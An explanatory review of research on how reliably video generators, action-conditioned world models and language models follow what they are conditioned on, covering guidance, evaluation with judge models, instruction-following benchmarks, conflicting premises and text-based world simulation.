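# How reliably video models, world models and language models can be steered by what they are conditioned on

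## What it means to condition a predictor, and how control is measured

A predictor is a model trained to produce likely data, such as text, video frames or numerical features, given other data, called the condition. For a chatbot, the condition is the conversation so far. For a video generator, it is a written prompt, often with a starting image, and for a learned robot simulator, it is a camera picture plus a list of motor commands. The condition specifies one of the many cases the model could depict, and the model predicts what someone would read or see in that case.

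A predictor that can be conditioned seems able to answer what-if questions. For example, an engineer could ask what happens when a robot arm reaches two centimetres too far to the left, and watch the predicted result as a video without risking damage to real objects. A system used only to answer questions is called an oracle. How useful its answers are depends on controllability, which is how reliably a change in the condition produces the matching change in the prediction. Everyday cases are a weak test of controllability because a model that predicts what usually happens, regardless of the condition, will mostly be right. Unusual cases are a harder test, such as a grasp that misses, a beach under snow, or tea as thick as molasses.

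### The kinds of predictor

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program writes the answer by drawing one, appending it to the text and repeating.

A text-to-video generator makes a clip from a prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models. They start from random noise, and a network called the denoiser removes a little of it at each step until a clip remains. In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) write the task as p(x|c), the probability of a clip x given a condition c, and sort the uses of video models by what c contains. Given only text, the model generates a clip of what the text describes. Given a first frame and text, it continues the scene in that frame. Given a frame and an action, it predicts how the world responds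 to the action.

That last type is an action-conditioned world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned system that estimates the probability of the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and an action. Applying the model repeatedly produces a rollout, a predicted future in which each step is based on the one before, so errors can carry forward.

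Some world models, called latent predictors, forecast learned features of the future instead of generating images. The standard example is the V-JEPA 2-AC model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). A frozen encoder turns each video frame into features. A second network then reads actions, arm positions and frame features in alternation and predicts the features of the next frame. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes how a planner can use such a model to predict the results of several candidate action sequences and compare each result with the features of a goal picture. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that this planning takes about 16 seconds per action, against about 4 minutes with generated pixels. However, because the model produces no images, people cannot check its predictions for visible errors, such as an object losing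 its shape.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) is a unified model, meaning that one network takes and produces language, images, video, sound and actions. It generates text token by token and everything else by denoising. Its input sequence starts with text and images meant for understanding, followed by the clean tokens that serve as the condition and then the noisy tokens that the network has to denoise. Each action token represents the change between one video token and the next. The network acts as a world model when the actions are clean and the video is noisy, but if the actions are noisy too, it proposes what the robot should do.

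### How the condition gets in

In a language model, the condition is the start of the sequence that the model continues. The prompt and the answer are both text, and apart from formatting markers, nothing in the architecture separates a stated fact from any other text.

A text-to-video generator usually encodes the prompt separately, as a list of vectors, and uses cross-attention to condition the video on them. For each patch of the video being generated, the model computes a weight for each prompt vector and adds a weighted mix of the vectors' content to the patch's representation. The prompt can therefore affect any part of the clip at any moment, but how strongly it does so depends on what the model learned in training.

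Actions are short lists of numbers. A robot arm might need ten per time step: three for movement, six for rotation and one for the gripper. A world model can turn these numbers into a vector and add it to the features of the matching frame. It can also use them to rescale and shift the features inside every block of the network. Or the gripper's commanded path can be drawn into the camera's view and the resulting map fed in alongside the picture, so that the command lines up with the pixels it should affect.

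Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, built nine such routes into the same five-billion-parameter video model, trained all nine versions on the same simulated data and compared them on four tasks. Rescaling inside every block had the lowest trajectory error, at 0.0137. Giving the actions a frame-sized slot in the sequence had an error of 0.0239, and the other seven routes, including cross-attention and plain addition, fell between 0.0302 and 0.0342. The maps did no better than plain addition, which is surprising given how much spatial help they seem to offer. The choice of route changed trajectory error by up to a factor of two and a half, but the share of clips that passed a visual quality check only ranged from 96.4% to 98.6%. Chen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for the ranking, which is based on only four tasks. They conclude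 that no route solves the problem by itself.

### When the prior outweighs the condition

A condition can reach every layer and still fail to control the output, because it competes with the model's prior, which is what the model would predict from the scene or topic alone.

Suppose a video model is given a scene of a robot arm in front of a cup, and the arm picks the cup up in 95% of similar training clips. From the scene alone, the odds of success are 19 to 1. The model is then also given a list of actions that turn up five times as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success fall to 19 × 1/5 = 3.8 to 1, a probability of about 79%. Most of the model's clips therefore still show the arm picking the cup up, even though the model has taken the actions into account.

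If the actions are only 5-to-1 evidence of failure, 79% is the right answer. But a gripper that closes ten centimetres away from the cup almost always fails, so the true ratio may be a thousand to one, which would put success below 2%. A model that has learned to treat such actions as 5-to-1 evidence still gives a 79% chance of success. When the error favours success, it is called optimism bias. Drawing more clips does not help, since about four in five will wrongly show success.

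### Classifier-free guidance

Diffusion models have a dial for this. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with and without the condition, by deleting the condition from a random share of the training examples. When the network generates, it makes two predictions at each denoising step, one with the condition and one without. The sampler takes the difference between them, multiplies it by a number w and adds the result to the prediction made without the condition. In terms of probabilities, the aim is to replace p(x|c) with something proportional to

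p(x) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^w

The bracket measures how much more likely the condition makes a clip, and raising w amplifies this effect. At w = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning. Ho and Salimans set ordinary conditioning at zero, so their strength is w minus 1. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes the same operation as tilting the distribution by the ratio of a clip's likelihood with the condition to its likelihood without it.

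In the cup example, setting w = 2 squares the 5-to-1 evidence, making it 25 to 1. The odds of success become 19 to 25, and the chance of success falls from 79% to about 43%. The table also includes a model that barely reacts to the actions and one that reacts in the wrong direction.

| What the model makes of the actions | Success at w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 for failure | 79.2% | 43.2% | 3.0% |
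| 1.1 to 1 for failure | 94.5% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| 1.5 to 1 for success (wrong direction) | 96.6% | 97.7% | 99.0% |

Guidance amplifies a model's existing reaction to the condition, so it fixes the first model, does almost nothing for the second and makes the third worse. A similar pattern appears in real generators. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, raised the guidance on Mochi, an open video model, for prompts written to provoke failure. With rare combinations, such as a snowy beach, the failure rate fell from 47.2% to 29.7%. With negations, such as a highway with no vehicles, stronger guidance repaired 17.1% of the failures, while a new random start repaired 25.0%. A third group of prompts called for an event late in the clip, such as a wave that flattens a sandcastle. The guidance scale is one number applied equally to every frame,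 so it cannot place an event at the end, and the failure rate did not really change (49.5% before, 52.7% after).

Kang and Zwicker argue that in these failures the model makes a good video of an easier prompt, such as the sandcastle without the wave or the highway without the "no vehicles" condition. Their score, called demand, is the change in the denoiser's prediction when the hard part is added back to the prompt, divided by the change the whole prompt makes compared with no prompt. A demand near 0 means that the hard part has almost no effect on the prediction. Rare combinations that failed had lower demand than those that succeeded, and stronger guidance repaired 64.9% of the failures with demand above 0.59 but only 38.5% of those below it. Failed negations had *higher* demand than successful ones. Kang and Zwicker infer that the negation pushed the prediction strongly towards the forbidden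 vehicles, but demand measures only the size of the change, not its direction. The correlations are small, the 0.59 threshold has a wide margin of error, and stronger guidance had different effects on another model, CogVideoX.

Developers of world models also apply guidance to actions. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) drops the whole action sequence in a tenth of training examples to make this possible, then uses a guidance strength of only 1.15. In the cup example, that would lower success from 79% to 75%. *CAER* (2026) drops actions at the same rate, but uses the difference between predictions with and without the action to find which parts of the picture the model treats as affected by it.

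*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) lists less variety and oversaturated colours as effects of strong guidance. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out why in a case simple enough to solve exactly. In their example, the conditional data have two peaks, at −3 and 3, and the unconditional model has a single peak at 0. Guidance of strength 3 pushes the two peaks out towards −9 and 9, where there was no data, and crowds samples towards the one output that the sampler would reach from zero noise. This exaggerates features and reduces variety. The result also shows that real guided samplers do not draw from the tilted distribution in the formula, so the table above shows only the direction and rough size of the effects.

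Guidance can make a clip match its prompt, but it gives anyone who wants an oracle no reason to trust how often an outcome appears across many clips. The 43% in the worked example is not a sound estimate, because it comes from counting the same evidence twice. It is closer to the truth only if the model's unguided predictions gave the evidence too little weight by about the same amount.

### Four tests

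"The model follows the prompt" can mean several things, and a model can pass a test for one of them but fail a test for another. For example, a model might be given a picture of a robot about to pour from an ordinary teapot, along with a prompt stating that the tea is as thick as molasses.

1. Does the output change with the condition? The pour should differ from the one that the model makes for ordinary tea.
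2. Does the output match the condition? The liquid should ooze. For written prompts this is prompt adherence, and for robot commands it is action following.
3. Is it physically consistent? The liquid should leave by the spout and fall downwards, and the gripper should not pass through the handle.
4. Is the outcome correct? The tea should take about as long to reach the cup as real molasses would from that pot.

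The first test is the easiest to run because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In *AcrossVAM1.0*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave their robot video predictor the correct instruction, then one from another clip. The error in the predicted movement changed by only 2.8 to 3.1%. They had aimed for 10%, and they call their model "text-assisted" instead of instruction-controlled. They also tested a program that repeats the last frame it was given. It beat their model on one standard measure of perceptual similarity, because most of the picture in a robot video doesn't move. A score averaged over the whole picture can therefore look good even when the prediction contains no motion.

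To measure action following, *UniAction* (2026) keeps the first frame and the prompt fixed and varies only the action, for instance by reversing a force or turning the camera another way. In the 410 clips generated this way, any systematic difference must come from the action. Human raters score action following separately from visual quality.

*PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this separation is useful. The study ran the molasses case and 29 others like it through four video generators. Each prompt stated a property that the picture could not show, such as weight, thickness or slipperiness. People rated the 119 usable clips on two scales, one for whether the physics looked plausible and one for whether the clip showed the stated property.

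| | Shows the stated property | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks plausible | 13 | 34 |
| Looks implausible | 15 | 57 |

Only 13 clips passed both tests. The property appeared in 28% of the plausible-looking clips and 21% of the implausible ones, so a viewer can learn almost nothing from good physics about whether the model used the condition. One generator, MAGI, had the best average score for plausibility and the worst for following the property. Its robot often barely moved, and a nearly motionless robot doesn't violate physical laws. MAGI produced 21 of the 34 plausible clips that ignored the property, but the other three generators also ignored it in half of their plausible clips. Each model generated only one clip per prompt, so it is unknown how much the results would change with another random start.

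The fourth test requires a reference, either a recording of the real event or a simulator that can run the same case. Chen and colleagues replay each list of actions in a robot simulator, use a separate network to recover the gripper's path from the generated video, and measure the distance between the two paths. On the simulator's own videos, the recovered positions are off by about 3 millimetres, so the measurement is accurate. But it covers only the gripper, so a video in which the arm moves perfectly and the cup jumps into the gripper by itself would still score well.

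Whether a prediction is correct also depends on which question the user is asking. Conditioning means considering only the cases where something is true, whatever made it true. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same situation if one thing had been different. A predictor trained on recordings learns conditional predictions directly, while a planner choosing actions needs predictions about interventions, which can differ from the conditional ones.

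### Judge models

People can't watch hundreds of thousands of clips, so most benchmarks score them with a judge model, a vision-language model that answers questions about a video. In *WBench* (2026), a typical example, the judge is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on about 6,000 annotated clips. It receives two frames per second and picks one of five grades, from Perfect to Bad, for realism and physical sense. Because the frames are half a second apart, the judge can miss an object that disappears for a quarter of a second.

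Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench-U* tests such judges on simulated scenes that either obey physics or break one rule on purpose, for example by making an object disappear or hover. To get credit for spotting a violation, a judge must also name the object and the moment. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 60.1%. One cause of the errors is that some models miss information when frames arrive as video. When Reka printed a random number on every frame and asked the models to read the numbers back, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 72% of them and Qwen3.5-plus none, yet both read every number when given the frames as separate pictures. Judges also tended to assume that an object that vanished near the edge of the picture had left the scene. The models know the physical rules but fail to see when they are broken. Scores rose sharply when Reka supplied the objects' positions as text, and Claude Opus 4.8's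 score on one task more than doubled.

The wording of the question matters too. A generic judge answers yes or no to whether the video correctly simulates the behaviour in the caption. *PhyMetric* (2026) compares that question with ones written for the particular scene, and uses several language models to write the expectations in case a judge favours expectations it wrote itself. Answers from 50 people serve as a ceiling for the judges, since some clips are too ambiguous for anyone to judge. *Physion-Eval* (2026) relies more on people, with three experts per clip marking when a physical glitch occurs, what kind it is and how bad it is.

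Judge errors can bias the measured success rate, by an amount that depends on the true rate. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the clips that follow the prompt and wrongly accepts 20% of those that do not. If half of all clips follow the prompt, the measured rate is 50%, which is correct. If only 10% do, the measured rate is 26%. The inflation is worst where success is rare, as it is on unusual and impossible requests. The judge and generator may also have learned from similar footage, in which case the judge's prior would lead it to count an event as present when the generator had left it out.

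Automatic scores can also be higher at worse settings. *Guidance Matters* (2026) finds that most measures used for text-to-image models give higher scores to pictures made with strong guidance, even when the colours are visibly oversaturated. A developer who tunes the guidance strength w against such a measure will set it too high and still see the score improve.

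## Language models given instructions and premises that conflict with what they learned

A person or a judge model has to decide whether a video shows tea as thick as molasses. Some requests for text are easier to check, because a few lines of Python can count the paragraphs in an essay or search it for a banned letter. Tests built on such requests measure how reliably a language model does what the prompt asks, but they provide little evidence about prediction, because a banned letter isn't a fact about the world. Other experiments test what a model concludes from a premise that contradicts its training, which is closer to the what-if questions an oracle would face.

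### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval, a test from 2023, has 25 types of constraint, and leading models now get nearly all of it right. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a harder successor with 58 new types. Each type comes with a Python function that checks whether the reply meets the constraint. For example, one constraint asks for a reply with two statements for every question. Each test prompt combines a real user's request with one or two constraints. When IFBench came out, leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. Grok 4.3 now has the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, at 83.3%. Part of that rise may come from training on similar constraints, since Pyatkin and colleagues also released 29 constraint types for training, with checking functions.

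Success rates fall quickly as a prompt gains constraints. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with one to twelve at a time. One example prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy with four constraints:

- the letter "e" appears nowhere
- there are exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences
- no word is longer than eight letters
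- the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" all appear.

The first constraint rules out both "renewable" and "energy". Four functions check the essay, and it passes only if all four accept it.

With eight constraints, the models met an individual constraint 40.7% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, and its rate of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, that happened at three or fewer. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chances multiply. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet all seven only 48% of the time. If every model met each constraint at the average rate of 40.7%, they would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so the 5.7% probably comes mostly from a few strong models. Planning the answer first did not help, and letting the models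 correct themselves or try five times delayed the collapse by only one or two constraints.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) objects to this kind of test because each added constraint also makes the task harder, so the number of constraints does not measure load alone. Vasileva's controls address part of this objection because prompts with more constraints did not contain harder types of constraint, and the order of the constraints hardly mattered. But at twelve constraints, the program that builds the prompts rejected about 98% of combinations as incompatible, so the remaining prompts are an unusual sample.

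Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, spread up to three IFBench constraints over a conversation and checked only the final reply. They kept a task only if a strong model had met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. Across 14 models, the average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of all tasks. The models met constraints from the first turn as often as recent ones, so forgetting does not explain the failures. Most of the open models answered without first writing out their reasoning, which lowers the average. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Vasileva tested the newest models, which may do better.

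Xu and colleagues also gave the models constraints on meaning, such as tone, audience and persona, and had three judge models score the replies. The models satisfied 90.6% of these individual requirements, compared with 37.5% of the format constraints. Judge models often disagree about single requirements, but changing the judge moved a model's overall score by at most 8.7 points, far too little to explain the difference. This result is encouraging for using language models as oracles, because a premise is a statement about meaning and seldom depends on letter counts.

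Format constraints can also make the answer worse. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) finds that adding constraints lowers performance on the underlying task, and that a reply can meet every constraint but have broken logic. Rewording the task to the same length without adding constraints lowered performance only negligibly. A user who wants a reliable prediction is therefore probably better off asking for it in a simple format.

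### Why text is a flexible condition

A sentence can state an abstraction ("the company is insolvent"), a negation ("there are no vehicles on the highway") or a rare combination ("the tea is as thick as molasses") as easily as an ordinary fact. A video generator has to turn the same sentence into pixels, using its prior to fill in the many details the sentence leaves open. A language model can write that the tea oozes from the spout without describing the kitchen. It also has no first frame of ordinary-looking tea that conflicts with the sentence.

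The training data also help. Novels, thought experiments, legal arguments and proofs by contradiction all state something untrue or unproven and then continue as if it were true. A model that learns to predict such texts has to learn to keep to a premise. Most video footage records real events, so apart from animation and special effects, it offers much less of this practice. Written examples are easy to find. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected what-if questions from public sites, including an alternate-history forum, a question site for people who design fictional worlds, and the *xkcd What If* series.

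### Passages that contradict learned facts

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the simplest kind of conflict by placing a sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer from the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. For four of the five models tested, it made little difference how well known the subject was.

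The models resisted the false sentence more when they had already answered the question. Jeripity Venkata let each model answer first, then showed it the same false sentence as a new source that disagreed. Claude then adopted the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, and all five models resisted more when the subject was well known. The prompt's instruction had an even larger effect. When told to answer only from the document, the models almost always did. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave the document's answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. At the upper end of that range, the document has too much influence, because the model repeats a false sentence it should have ignored.

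Earlier studies got different results on how often models fall back on what they learned. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept the learned answer about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models switched to the answer in the passage they were given about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the passages. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name in an existing text and left other details that still fitted the original name, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Xie and colleagues also tested newer models, so the passages may not fully explain the difference.

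A model can answer all of these questions by copying a name. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used harder ones. They asked each model about a topic in several wordings to find the answer it had learned, then prepared passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model has learned that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative is the planet's gravity and the absurd one is a dance party. Contradictions had almost no effect when the model only had to copy out the right sentence. When it had to interpret the passage and choose between four answers, contradictions lowered every model's accuracy, even though the prompt said to rely only on the passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its learned answer.

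Sun and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage matched that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Absurd contradictions influenced the model less than plausible ones, which helps when the passage is a distraction, but an oracle's user may need the model to accept a premise that sounds absurd.

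Language models handle premises that are new to them better than premises that contradict what they learned. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 12 questions on each of 100 Wikipedia introductions about famous topics. Each introduction also had ten versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones but the logic of the questions stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% correct on the real articles to 92.3% on the invented ones, an increase of almost 80% in its error rate. All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Accuracy fell further when an article mixed real and invented details, and was lowest when about half were invented. A mixed article contradicts what the model knows about real people and places, while a fully invented one is only unfamiliar.

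Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the fact from the original article. Familiar material seems to make the reasoning easier without simply supplying the answer, though Tighidet and colleagues could not identify how. The rate may be higher for passages that keep the real names, because fully invented articles contain few cues to the original.

Reasoning raises accuracy in these tests but doesn't remove the advantage of familiar facts. Tighidet and colleagues found that a version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering scored 15.0 points higher than one that doesn't on the real articles, and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones. The gap between real and invented articles therefore grew slightly. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at high effort, although this increase could be noise.

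### Working out what follows from a premise

A model can accept a premise and still fail to work out its consequences. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number", followed by the question of whether 6 is divisible by 2. The model has to understand that the question is about a changed world and then infer what else changes. It could repeat that 6 is prime and still answer from ordinary arithmetic. The right answer is also unclear, because the premise contradicts the rest of arithmetic and the question doesn't specify which part to give up.

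In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to override one learned fact, that Paris is in France, while still using another, that the tower is in Paris. The prompt leaves out the tower's location, so the model cannot rely on the prompt alone.

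In their main experiment, Yamin and colleagues gave models a statement about cause and effect, followed by a yes-or-no question that depended on it. GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5 (Thinking) scored 90% or more when the statement agreed with common knowledge, and 60% to 75% when the statement added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy named Timmy eat vegetables. When the statement contradicted common knowledge, both models fell to around 50%, which is no better than guessing. This is the worst result for reasoning models in any of these experiments, but it may partly reflect the questions. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts, but a careful reader might still say no, because too much water kills a cactus and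 the premise doesn't change that.

Formal logic avoids this ambiguity because the premises alone settle the answer. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) used arguments built from true statements, such as "all Siamese are cats", and from reversed ones, such as "all cats are Siamese". Over these and five other sets of problems, 11 models averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusion agreed with the facts and 58% when it did not. The gap did not widen with longer chains of reasoning, but it exceeded 30 points for two forms of argument that involve negation. Language models therefore also have some trouble with negation, even though text can state it easily. The overall gap fell from 14 points to 7 when the prompt had the model judge whether the conclusion was true in the real world before judging whether it followed from the premises.

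Stronger models are much less prone to judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models arguments such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", which is valid but has a false conclusion. Weak models did up to 46.9 points better when logic and common sense agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for the best models.

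Most what-if questions that people care about have no such fixed answer. Wang and colleagues asked six models 220 such questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. A judge model, GPT-5.4, broke each reply into a graph of causes and effects and checked whether the reply supported every link. It also scored the reply against a list of requirements for that question, such as staying with the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score averages the two results. Wang and colleagues then looked for specific faults in the replies that scored below 60.

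| Model | Final score (out of 100) | Weak replies that drift from the premise | Weak replies with a missing or unsupported causal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

Every model left gaps in its causal explanations more often than it departed from the premise. Even weak replies usually stayed in the imagined world, but they did not explain how one thing would lead to another. The scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters). The scores measure whether an answer is coherent and complete, and nobody can check whether it is true. GPT-5.5 may also score higher because the judge is from its own model family.

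### What training as an assistant changes

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which it learns from examples of good replies and from rewards. A base model treats "Suppose Paris is in Italy" as a clue about what kind of document it is continuing, such as a novel, a puzzle or a joke. An assistant normally treats the same sentence as a premise to reason from, which makes the assistant far easier to use as an oracle.

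Post-training can improve instruction following. Pyatkin and colleagues used their checking functions to reward an eight-billion-parameter model each time it met a constraint. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The training can make a model favour the constraint over the task. If the prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to put the no-repetition rule ahead of the recipe.

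Post-training can also make a model less accurate when the user wants to know how likely various outcomes are. Suppose that 30% of people would turn down a certain offer. A good predictor asked many times what a person would do should answer "turn it down" about 30% of the time. An assistant that has learned to give the single best answer may answer "accept" every time. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training helps with many tasks that have one correct answer, but can narrow the range of a model's outputs and make their frequencies less accurate. Strong guidance has a similar effect on image and video generators. The paper also finds that post-training can reduce in-context steerability, which is how well information in the prompt shifts the model towards a different spread of answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that this loss grows with training pressure.

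*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well models predict what people do in experiments. Base models predicted better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, and slightly larger for reasoning models than for ordinary assistants. But across successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the base models got better at predicting people, and their advantage over the assistants grew.

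Yamin and colleagues suspect that assistant training also makes false premises harder to accept, because it rewards answers that agree with known facts. They didn't test this on GPT-4o or GPT-5. Small models that they trained from scratch on invented facts, without assistant training, also had trouble combining a new premise with stored facts. Fine-tuning these models to do so often damaged the facts they had already learned. Assistant training may add to the problem, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

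## Language models as simulators of what an action does

A language model can read a description of the current situation and an action, then write what happens next. This makes it an action-conditioned world model that uses words instead of video frames. In a text game, a program computes the result of every action, so researchers can check the model's predictions exactly. They have no such check for questions about real history, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread.

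### One transition, step by step

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes each situation as a list of objects and their properties. In one example, a cup is in a sink and the action is "turn on sink".

| Object | Before | Direct effect of the action | After the environment's own changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | off | on | on |
| Cup | empty | empty | full of water |
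| Stove | unrelated to the action | unchanged | unchanged |

The action only turns on the sink. The cup then fills because of the game's rules about running water. A correct prediction has to include both changes and keep the stove as it was. The model also predicts the score and whether the game is over.

Wang and colleagues collected 76,369 transitions between game states from 31 short games about science and common sense, and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. Most prompts included the rules of the game. GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the changes that an action directly causes, but at most 49.7% of the changes that the environment makes by itself. Without the rules, the second figure fell to 24.4%. When GPT-4 had to predict both kinds of change at once, it mainly predicted the action's effects and often left other properties unchanged, including some that it updated correctly when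 asked about them separately. Many of its errors involved arithmetic, such as calculating a new temperature.

The best score for predicting a whole step in which something changed was 59.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that at this accuracy, a ten-step rollout would be fully correct less than 1% of the time (0.599^10). This estimate is pessimistic for ordinary play, since many actions change nothing and are easier to predict. Four of the researchers also did the task on five games where GPT-4 did especially badly. They scored 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

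### What training on transitions changes

GPT-4 relied on the prompt alone, but later studies trained models on recorded transitions. *RLVR-World* (2025) used the ByteSized32 data from Wang and colleagues' study and gave a model an all-or-nothing reward for each prediction. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy by 34.7 points on steps where nothing changes but by only 8.9 points on steps where something does, so most of the improvement came from recognising when an action has no effect.

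In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 to 160,000 recorded interactions per environment. They compared it with much larger models given three examples in the prompt. The table shows how often each model predicted the next response word for word.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
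| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (a shopping site) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching can mark a correct prediction wrong when the same event can be worded in several ways, as in TextWorld. The ALFWorld and SciWorld scores overstate the model's ability because the simulator starts with a full description of the initial state, which can include things the player cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The 99.9% shows that the model learned the rules of the household, but it does not test whether the model could guess what is in the drawer.

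Rule-based environments also need less data. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 interactions in the first three environments and about 70,000 in WebShop, but was still rising at 160,000 in StableToolBench.

### How errors grow over a rollout

To test longer predictions, Li and colleagues had a language-model agent choose actions for a whole task inside the simulator, then replayed those actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. With the fine-tuned Qwen model as simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

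The WebShop result is better than the model's one-step accuracy suggests. A model that is right 79% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 10% chance of getting ten steps in a row exactly right. Many of its errors must therefore not have harmed the plan, such as a wrong product that the agent never clicked on. The worst errors came from search results, which the simulator had to generate itself. When Li and colleagues started the rollout from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

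The simulators were less reliable for agents that behaved unusually. Li and colleagues had trained them on GPT-4o's actions, and weaker agents often did things that GPT-4o would not. In one SciWorld experiment, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the same amount of training data came from four different agents. For an oracle, this matters more than the high averages, because people are likely to ask it about actions that nobody normally takes.

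### When other people also act

In most real situations, the outcome of an action also depends on what other people do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this with records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and the orders take effect together. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's. With sixteen times as much training data, accuracy rose to 93.8% with every player's orders but only to 24.4% with one player's.

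Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the other players' orders are secret. Ni and colleagues also tried a program that predicts those orders by imitating human players and then applies the real rules. It got 24.7% of boards right, about the same as the best fine-tuned model. Exact matching also doesn't measure how well a model estimates the probability of each possible board.

The missing orders lower accuracy more when the model predicts several steps in a row from its own output. After five such steps, Qwen3-8B scored 94.1 out of 100 when given every player's orders and 55.4 when given only one player's. The measure gives partial credit for each unit on the board. When the model received the true board before each step, the scores were 97.9 and 86.5.

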